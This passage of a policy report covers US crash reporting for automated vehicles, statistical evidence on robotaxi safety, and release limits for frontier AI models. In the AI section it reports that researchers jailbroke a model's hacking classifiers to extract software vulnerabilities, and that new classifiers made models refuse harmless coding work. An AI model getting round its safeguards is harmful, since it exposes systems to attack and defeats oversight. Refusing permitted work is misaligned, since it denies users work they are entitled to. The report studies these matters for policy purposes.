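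The civil penalty was about 1 percent of the maximum that now applies, and neither payment mattered much to a company the size of General Motors. Cruise lost far more when it had to stop its service. The criminal case probably worries other companies more, because it showed that leaving a fact out of a crash report can lead to a criminal case.

In August 2025 NHTSA began an inquiry covering an estimated 2.6 million vehicles because Tesla had submitted numerous reports months after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The deadline at the time was generally one or five days after the company learned of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information in September and another, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025),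 in October. It does not appear to have announced a result.

If NHTSA wanted to make an example of Tesla, the law would allow a penalty of up to $139 million, a maximum that fifty reports, each 100 days late, would reach. But Tesla could argue that the deadline runs from the day it had notice of a crash, and that a broken data system had kept it from getting notice. Other companies will learn from the outcome how much a poor detection system can cost them.

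### Why the counts mislead

By August 2025, Tesla had filed 2,308 of the more than 2,600 reports on Level 2 crashes, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Tesla also had by far the most such cars on the road. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against comparing companies on these counts, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive.

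Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 100 million miles and another reports 20 over 5 million. The second reports fewer crashes but four times as many per mile. If the second learns of only half its crashes while the first learns of all of them, the second's true rate is eight times the first's.

Companies differ greatly in how much they learn about crashes. Robotaxis carry many sensors and constantly send data to their operators, who therefore learn of nearly every collision. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some manufacturers hear of a crash only if a customer complains. The order does not require them to do more to find out about crashes. A carmaker that improves its crash detection will therefore report more crashes, which will make its cars appear more dangerous.

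Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed how much the reports can miss. Drivers of Ford Mustang Mach-Es were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, when they ran into stationary cars at more than 70 miles per hour. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators called.

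Ford's cars sent data to the company, but not whether an airbag had deployed. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that the Level 2 database probably does not show the full extent of such crashes. In April 2026, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to alert their manufacturer to any reportable crash (NTSB 2026). It also gave up on an older recommendation that manufacturers report the miles driven with automation switched on, and marked NHTSA's response to it as unacceptable.

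Consumer Reports instead proposed that any company technically able to monitor its cars be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which it said already covers information from any source. This did not address the complaint, which was about companies that receive no information because they never set up their systems to collect it.

The public also sees less than NHTSA does. Companies may claim confidentiality for the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These details would best help an outsider judge whether the automation was at fault. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. NHTSA can reject a confidentiality claim and has promised to keep reviewing what companies black out.

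Senators Markey and Blumenthal brought these complaints together in a letter to NHTSA in June 2026. A Reuters investigation had questioned Tesla's claims that its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is far safer than a human driver. According to the letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Tesla counted only those of its own crashes in which airbags deployed, but compared them with a federal count of crashes that ended in a tow, which includes many milder ones. The senators added that Tesla compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, and that it counted a crash against the system only if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact, while the order uses 30 seconds.

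The senators wanted companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any safety claim they make in public. They also wanted reports of cars blocking emergency vehicles, stopping suddenly or breaking traffic laws. They asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact its crash details, and wrote that no other company routinely redacts its own.

NHTSA had already said in May that adding mileage would change the order's purpose, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. The agency is right that it can find a defect without knowing a fleet's mileage. Seven collisions with gates are enough to show that a car has trouble with gates. But the Transportation Department also argues for faster deployment on the grounds that it will make roads safer, and the order's data cannot show whether that is true. Reporting mileage would be a small burden for robotaxi operators, who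 know how far their cars have driven, and a larger one for carmakers whose Level 2 cars do not send data back, so NHTSA could reasonably start with the robotaxis.

### Turning the order into a rule or a law

Brooks complained that the draft House bill would require less crash reporting than the order does, and the February text of the SELF DRIVE Act supports this on most points. It would have covered only the kinds of serious crash that companies must now report within five days, and would have given companies at least 30 days to report them. It would also have ended the requirement to report lesser crashes monthly.

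NHTSA estimates that companies will have to report about 5,425 crashes involving automated driving each year, about 2,615 of them in monthly reports. The bill would have removed the monthly reports, nearly half the total. Waymo's seven collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, so under the bill most of them would probably have gone unreported unless a car needed a tow. The bill's advantage was its quarterly mileage reports. Congress could get the benefits of both by keeping the order's list of reportable crashes and adding mileage reports.

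The current version of the order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA could withdraw it sooner. Early in the second Trump administration, some people speculated that it would, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but the agency loosened the order and kept it.

NHTSA is drafting a proposal to turn the order into a regulation. Regulations are harder to drop than orders, because an agency has to propose the repeal, take comments and justify its decision. A regulation could also cover every company that makes or runs these systems, including those that NHTSA has not yet named. NHTSA has invited evidence on whether 30 seconds is the right window, and the public will be able to raise mileage and school buses again when commenting on the proposal. If the proposal simply copies the 2025 version of the order, it would keep the current gaps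 for years.

### What the order changed in practice

The order's clearest effect is on what NHTSA knows. Investigators no longer depend on the press to learn that a robotaxi has hit someone, and by 2024 their investigations of automated cars relied heavily on crash reports filed under the order, according to Fortune (2024). When NHTSA began investigating Tesla cars for breaking traffic laws in October 2025, it cited at least nine of the crash reports by number (NHTSA). The reports also gave the agency leverage over Zoox, which filed a recall although it did not think its cars had a defect.

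There is much less evidence that the order prevented injuries. Waymo and Zoox found and fixed their own faults, and in one case Zoox had nearly finished doing so before its report was due. The order could make more difference for privately owned Level 2 cars, because their manufacturers may not know about a crash or may blame the driver, but the reports on those cars are also the least complete. The order may also have made companies more honest, though this is harder to measure. After the Cruise penalties, a company that wants to play down a crash has to weigh the risk of a criminal case.

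NHTSA could show the order's effect more clearly by publishing four dates for each recall: when the company first knew of the fault, when it reported a crash, when the agency first asked about it, and when the repair reached the cars. If repairs usually begin before NHTSA asks, the order mainly documents them. If they speed up after NHTSA asks, the order has probably prevented some crashes, and researchers could use mileage data to estimate how many by comparing the rate of the same kind of crash before and after the repair.

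Since the June 2025 amendment, manufacturers have not had to report Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow. Researchers could also test this change by looking for those crashes in police records and insurance claims. If they find clusters that point to a defect NHTSA had not noticed, the agency cut the reporting requirement too far. The same records would show what share of reportable crashes each manufacturer misses, which NHTSA would need to know before it could fairly compare manufacturers' crash counts.

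## What the crash record shows, and how many miles it takes to know

To judge a fleet's safety from NHTSA's crash reports, you have to divide the number of crashes by the miles the fleet drove. Waymo is the only driverless operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to do this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That is enough to show that they injure people much less often than human drivers do, but barely enough to say anything about deaths.

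### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. If its true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths happen independently of each other, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rn). That chance drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the fleet would have killed someone at least 19 times out of 20, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. To show that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, the company has to drive until the bound falls to the human rate:

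miles needed without a death = 3 ÷ human deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. The rate was 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*), which gives 273 million, and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*), which gives 294 million. The full-year figure is the better benchmark because the first half of 2025 also had a lower rate (1.05) than the year as a whole.

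A fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year as in the earlier example, would need a little over two years to cover 273 million miles. Zoox's 105 cars would need about 52 years. Both figures assume no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, or three and a half years for the larger fleet. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing the cars are 20 percent better than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 90 years for 2,500 cars.

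The calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. If a company changed its software every month and counted only the current version's miles, 2,500 cars would collect about 10 million miles per version. After a month without a death, the company could conclude only that the death rate was below about 29 per 100 million miles, some 26 times the human rate. Counting only the current version is too strict, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged and the older miles are still some evidence of how safe the new version is. There is no agreed way to decide how much weight to give them.

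Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and argues that splitting them by version would weaken the statistics. Its total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it drove more than a third of its miles in the first half of 2026. Recent versions therefore count heavily in the average, but a fault introduced by last month's update would barely affect it.

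Injury crashes are common enough to check the safety of each software version. Over those 10 million miles, human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates would be in about 39 injury crashes, and cars with Waymo's average record would be in about 7. A regulator could tell these two records apart within a month. It would still have to assume that software that rarely injures people also rarely kills them, which is reasonable for ordinary crashes but less so for unusual ones.

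### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed studies. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. It found 85 percent fewer serious injuries, 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

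Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website. It takes its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, and publishes their identification numbers so that others can check them. The human crashes come from police records in the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

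The results through June 2026 are as follows. The first two rows are worked out from the percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
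| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

With only three serious crashes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious injuries could be between 85 and 99 percent. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, roughly 79 to 85 percent.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos. Over 50 million miles, the Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate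 was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The judgments are subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the result. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers should have counted 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they dismissed. The companies' reports mention the police in only 16 percent of all the crashes the researchers dismissed. The study relies on Waymo for the mileage because no other source exists.

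It also shows that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven vehicles, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Needless braking would cause more crashes of this second kind, and this is also where Waymo's own figures show the smallest improvement.

The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate only 35 percent below the human rate there, Waymo's weakest result apart from Austin, where it had two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, its best result for injuries. Much of the gap comes from different human benchmarks. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counted 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, adjusted for dense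 streets and unreported crashes, is 6.71. The adjustments are sensible, but they greatly affect the result. Even against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about half the human rate.

Insurance claims can include crashes that nobody reported to the police. In a peer-reviewed study covering 3.8 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88 percent lower and injury claims 92 percent lower. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

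Empty cars explain some of the drop in injuries, since about half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to hurt. But by Waymo's figures, crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 percent, and those don't depend on whether the car has passengers. Empty trips also add traffic, but at Waymo's injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injuries rose.

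All of these benchmarks include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a fleet is not safe just because it crashes less often than people do, and comparing Waymo with how well a sober, attentive person could drive would be a stricter test. Waymo makes that comparison in simulation, because there is no public data on how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

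### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough to compare them. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crash in its data through 2024. Human drivers on the same kinds of roads were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

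By June 2026 the expected number had grown to about six. Waymo had three crashes involving serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless some crashes are still missing a police report. Three fatal crashes would be weak evidence that Waymo is less deadly than human drivers, and zero or one would be fairly strong evidence. Waymo could settle this by publishing its number of fatal crashes.

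It would also have to define a fatal crash. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's method would count this as a fatal Waymo crash, because it includes every crash in which something touches its car, whoever caused it. A count of deaths that Waymo caused would probably leave it out.

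### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. Human drivers in Austin would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had about a 30% chance of having none. Tesla's much larger mileage totals come from driver assistance, with a person watching the road. Tesla also withholds its accounts of crashes, so the IIHS method would not work for it.

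Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of which were at least possibly worth reporting to the police. None of the ten appears to have happened in driverless operation. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because Zoox does not publish its mileage. NHTSA could calculate one, because Zoox's 2025 exemption required the company to report each car's monthly mileage. At 5 million miles a year, two months of driving without an injury crash would show that Zoox injures people less often than human drivers do. If NHTSA published the mileage figures, the public would soon know how Zoox compares with human drivers on injuries, though not on deaths.

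### What the averages leave out

Crash rates leave out cases where a car endangers people without crashing. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, which led to the December 2025 recall. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymos have also driven through a police standoff in Los Angeles and onto flooded roads, and that robotaxis have blocked firefighters and paramedics. If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death does not count as a crash. Fire crews cannot easily move the cars themselves, because "they're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison told Bloomberg in an interview reprinted by Claims Journal.

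The bill Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2026 would require a 24-hour hotline between emergency crews and companies, and digital barriers to keep the cars away from emergency scenes. Waymo supports it. An earlier Mullin bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would do more to improve the statistics because it would make companies publish cases in which their cars stopped unexpectedly or blocked emergency crews. Researchers could then calculate how often these happen per mile too.

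In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. In Waymo's statistics this should be one of seven pedestrian injuries, compared with the 93 that human drivers would have caused, which is an excellent record. The investigators are asking a narrower question, whether the car drove as carefully as it should have near a school. A fleet could be safer than the average driver everywhere and still drive too fast around children, and seven crashes are too few to show whether it does.

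### One fault, thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, as Waymo's cars did with construction zones. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos sat motionless in San Francisco traffic at once.

This undermines the 3/n calculation, which assumes that deaths are independent. Suppose a fleet of 2,500 cars never makes an ordinary mistake. But each year it has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a situation nobody foresaw, in which the software kills 14 people before the company stops the cars. On average the fleet kills 1.4 people a year, about as many as human drivers would over the same 125 million miles. Yet it has about four chances in five of covering 273 million miles without a death. If deaths were independent, a fleet with the same average would have one chance in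 20.

The variety of situations the cars have met therefore matters as much as the number of miles. Waymo's five cities have little snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Its comparisons also exclude freeways, because it has driven few miles on them.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because once Waymo finds a fault, it can correct it in every car. There is no such fix for human drivers who text. But an update can also introduce a new fault everywhere at once. Companies can limit this risk by giving a new version to a few cars first. If 125 of the 2,500 cars ran it for a month, they would drive about half a million miles. Human drivers would have about two injury crashes over that distance, and software with five times the human crash rate would have about ten. A trial of that size would catch software that bad but miss a modest decline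 in safety.

### Regulation or company practice?

Waymo's low injury rate seems to be due more to Waymo than to its regulators. The clearest evidence is the contrast with Cruise, which operated in San Francisco under the same state agencies and federal reporting order. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares the two companies' early driverless driving there. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, counting minor ones, and Cruise had about 60. These rates are based on about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, so both are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

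Waymo's results also vary little from state to state. Its injury crash rate is 0.52 per million miles in Austin, 0.56 in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco, 0.81 in Atlanta and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If California's permits made the cars much safer, San Francisco and Los Angeles should have clearly lower rates, and they don't. Streets differ between cities, though, so a modest effect could exist without showing up in these rates.

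Some of Waymo's practices probably help. It expanded slowly, from 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco. Its cars can also request help from remote staff in confusing situations, which Waymo considers part of the reason it could grow safely. The federal data cannot show how much this help contributes, because companies do not have to report how often it happens.

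Regulators deserve more credit for Cruise's exit from the driverless market. In 2023 Cruise accounted for 38 of the 54 driverless crashes that IIHS judged possibly worth reporting to the police. In 2024 it accounted for none, because it had stopped running driverless cars after California suspended its permits. The overall record of driverless cars since then has been good partly because the worse of the two large operators had left.

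Rules may also have shaped practices that seem to be Waymo's own choice. After what happened to Uber and Cruise, Waymo has reason to expand slowly, and its managers may set internal standards at the level they expect officials to accept. They may also fear lawsuits, bad publicity or hurting someone, and crash data cannot distinguish between these motives.

One way to test a rule, such as California's compulsory safety case in 2026, is to compare Waymo before and after the change, using Phoenix and Austin as controls. This could detect a local effect, such as a change in how the company responds to emergency crews. But if the rule led Waymo to improve its software, the cars in Phoenix and Austin would improve too, and the comparison would show no effect even though the rule had worked.

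A better test would compare companies that operate in California with companies that operate only in states with lighter rules, using injury crashes per mile on similar streets before and after the change. If the California companies improved more, the rule probably helped. If companies within California differed from each other as much as Waymo and Cruise did, company practice would still matter more than the permit.

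Even this test would take a lot of driving, because the safer a fleet is, the fewer crashes there are to compare. By Kalra and Paddock's method, detecting a 20 percent fall in Waymo's injury rate would take about 185 million miles. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week, so that would take its whole fleet most of a year. Counting more frequent events, such as cars blocking emergency crews or California's new traffic notices, would give an answer sooner if other states recorded them too.

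The test is impossible today because companies other than Waymo do not publish their miles. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving, and to keep one record per crash. They had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 incidents before they could start, and they warn that reading every account by hand cannot continue as fleets grow.

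## Release limits for frontier AI: what a cap can and cannot do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, two of the companies that build them, OpenAI and Anthropic, released some models in steps, starting with a small group of customers, sometimes under pressure from the US government. No federal law sets a numerical limit on AI releases like the exemption cap for cars. A cap for AI could limit how many people use a new model, how many copies run at once, or how much work the copies do.

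### What a cap would count

A carmaker has to build every car, so a limit on the number of cars also roughly limits their total mileage. Once a company has trained a model, another copy costs only the chips and electricity to run it, so the same model can serve a thousand people one week and a hundred million the next. A single customer may build an app with millions of users, or run thousands of agents at once (programs that use the model to carry out tasks without a person directing each step). A limit on the number of customers would therefore do little to limit how much the model is used.

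A limit on how much work a model does would be closer to a mileage limit, and companies could easily enforce one because they already meter each account. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 on July 1, it let many subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That was a commercial decision, but a regulator could set a similar allowance and raise it as evidence came in.

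### One user in a million

Limiting how much work an AI model does helps less if a few users account for most of the danger. A badly driven robotaxi can hurt only the people near it, while an AI model might help one skilled attacker shut down a power grid. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage (Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). If 2,500 busy robotaxis killed people at the same rate as human drivers, they would take more than 30 years to kill 50.

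Suppose each user has a small chance p of being both willing and able to cause a disaster with the model. With n users, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses two made-up values of p. The lower one stands for a group of users whom the company has screened.

| Users | If p is one in a million | If p is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
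| 90,000 | 8.6% | 0.09% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A driverless fleet 100 times larger is expected to have 100 times as many crashes. In this AI example, going from 1 million unscreened users to 100 million raises the chance of a disaster only from 63 percent to nearly 100, because it was already high. A cap on users reduces the risk a lot when it is very tight, but hardly at all once the model is popular. Making each user 100 times less likely to be dangerous has the same effect as having 100 times fewer users, so screening users matters more than limiting their number.

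The calculation treats one disaster as just as bad as several. For fraud or spam, where each misuse adds a little harm, a cap on use would work much as it does for cars.

### Faults that people go looking for

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was open to the public, with smaller AI systems called classifiers blocking requests that looked like hacking. Amazon researchers found a way past the classifiers, known as a jailbreak, and got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. On June 12, after learning of the Amazon report, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched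 both models off for everyone.

Every copy of Fable 5 had the same weakness, just as every Waymo had the same trouble with construction zones. But cars come across construction zones by chance, whereas people search for jailbreaks on purpose, and anyone who finds one can post it online, where thousands of others could start using it by the next day. A month without trouble is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a robotaxi.

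The repair also reached every copy at once. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding, much as a low exemption cap keeps safe cars off the road.

### Nothing to be exempt from

The exemption cap limits how many cars may break federal vehicle standards. Federal law sets no such standards for frontier models, so a company needs no exemption to release one, and a cap would need some other trigger.

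An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 could supply a threshold for a cap. It tells agencies to design classified tests of how well models can hack and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). A test of ability is a much better guide to danger than a car's missing brake pedal, but outsiders cannot check a classified test, and this one covers only cyber capabilities.

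Officials would still have to decide when a covered model is safe enough. Anthropic pointed out that companies and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. When it repeated the Amazon test on weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, it found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that holding everyone to the standard the government had applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026).

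Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it badly wanted its product back. But it was right to ask what the new model added to what people could already do. NHTSA reasoned similarly about Nuro's delivery vehicle, comparing it with an otherwise identical one that met the standards. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique.

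### Models that nobody can call back

The order of June 12 worked because customers reached Fable 5 only through services that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. No government order could retrieve those copies. Exempted cars can also stay on the road after an exemption ends, but the manufacturer must still repair their defects.

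Staged release of a model with published weights therefore includes one step that nobody can undo. The company can limit access to the model on its own servers for as long as it likes, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer control who uses them or with which safeguards. A cap could only delay publication. Theft of the weights would also end the company's control, and the *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra lists encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model) among the protections OpenAI added around the model.

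### What a small release can teach

Limited exposure produces evidence about AI models, as it does about cars, and usually much faster. If a thousand partners each give a new model 100 tasks and nothing goes seriously wrong, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 3 in 100,000 tasks, by the rule used earlier for fleets without a death. Partners could do that many tasks in a day, while Zoox's 105 cars would have to drive for decades to provide any evidence about their rate of deaths.

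But if the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate just under that bound would mean almost 3,000 serious failures daily. A preview can reveal common faults but can't rule out rare ones, and the worst outcomes in the FRONTIER Act's definition would have to be extremely rare to be tolerable.

Previews with trusted customers also reveal little about misuse, because companies choose those customers for being unlikely to misuse the model. Similarly, testing a robotaxi in Phoenix reveals little about how it handles snow. To learn how well the safeguards hold up, somebody has to attack them during the preview. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by opening a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promising the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models.

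The Amazon bypass suggests that more of this work could happen earlier. Anthropic lists Amazon among its Glasswing partners. If Anthropic had asked those partners to attack Fable 5's classifiers for a few weeks before June 9, it would have had a fair chance of learning of the weakness before the public had access.

### How companies staged their releases in 2026

In April, Anthropic had limited access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Tom's Hardware cites as a previous case of an American lab holding back a frontier model over security concerns. The June executive order then made previews for chosen partners something like official policy. Under its voluntary framework, a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. A rejected May draft had allowed up to 90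 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The government's testing may build on the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI already had voluntary agreements with the major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)). The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers.

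In late June the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI agreed, and said it would keep testing during the preview (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*). The limits ended about two weeks later.

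OpenAI applied its own rules to its next model, Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

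More tests confirmed the rating. At the Critical level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. It kept the strongest cyber tools for a limited group and gave everyone else a version whose safeguards can pause or stop a task. The company said these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

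These arrangements resemble NHTSA's operational authorizations more than the exemption cap, because the classifiers and access lists set what a model will do and for whom. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were like one car with two sets of permissions. But AI releases move much faster. Zoox had to give NHTSA 45 days to review a change, which is longer than OpenAI took to go from its first warning about Astra to a public release.

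### Who can refuse the next step

No American agency clearly has the kind of legal power over frontier models that NHTSA has over Zoox's cars. The executive order provides that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing".

| Arrangement | What can widen | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Operational authorization for Zoox | Streets, speeds, weather | NHTSA |
| California deployment permit | Territory, hours, road types | The state DMV |
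| Waymo's safety board | Software, fleet, territory | Three Waymo executives |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Development and release | OpenAI |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Access before public release | The developer, since taking part is voluntary |
| Export order against Anthropic | Access for foreign nationals | The Commerce Department |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Nothing; the institute only reports | The developer |

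Officials can do more than their formal powers suggest. According to unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. When the limits ended, a White House official said the administration had not approved anything, because OpenAI needed no permission (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but a company in its position would find it hard to refuse. The request came about two weeks after Anthropic had been forced to pull two models, and Fortune (2026) compared the two cases.

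The legal basis for the export order was unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely one. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce has often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. It published neither the order nor its reasons. Some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February.

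NHTSA, by contrast, has promised to publish the letters that change Zoox's terms, so other developers can learn what the agency expects. Nobody could learn much from the Anthropic order except that a company might lose its product for nearly three weeks over a jailbreak. Just Security also refers readers to an article that calls the episode "The Mythos Recall". A car recall leaves a public record, but for Fable 5 the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

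Altman called a voluntary government review of Astra "productive" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)), but he had earlier told staff that the GPT-5.6 arrangement was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach. Anthropic wants rules written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers.

### Harm before release

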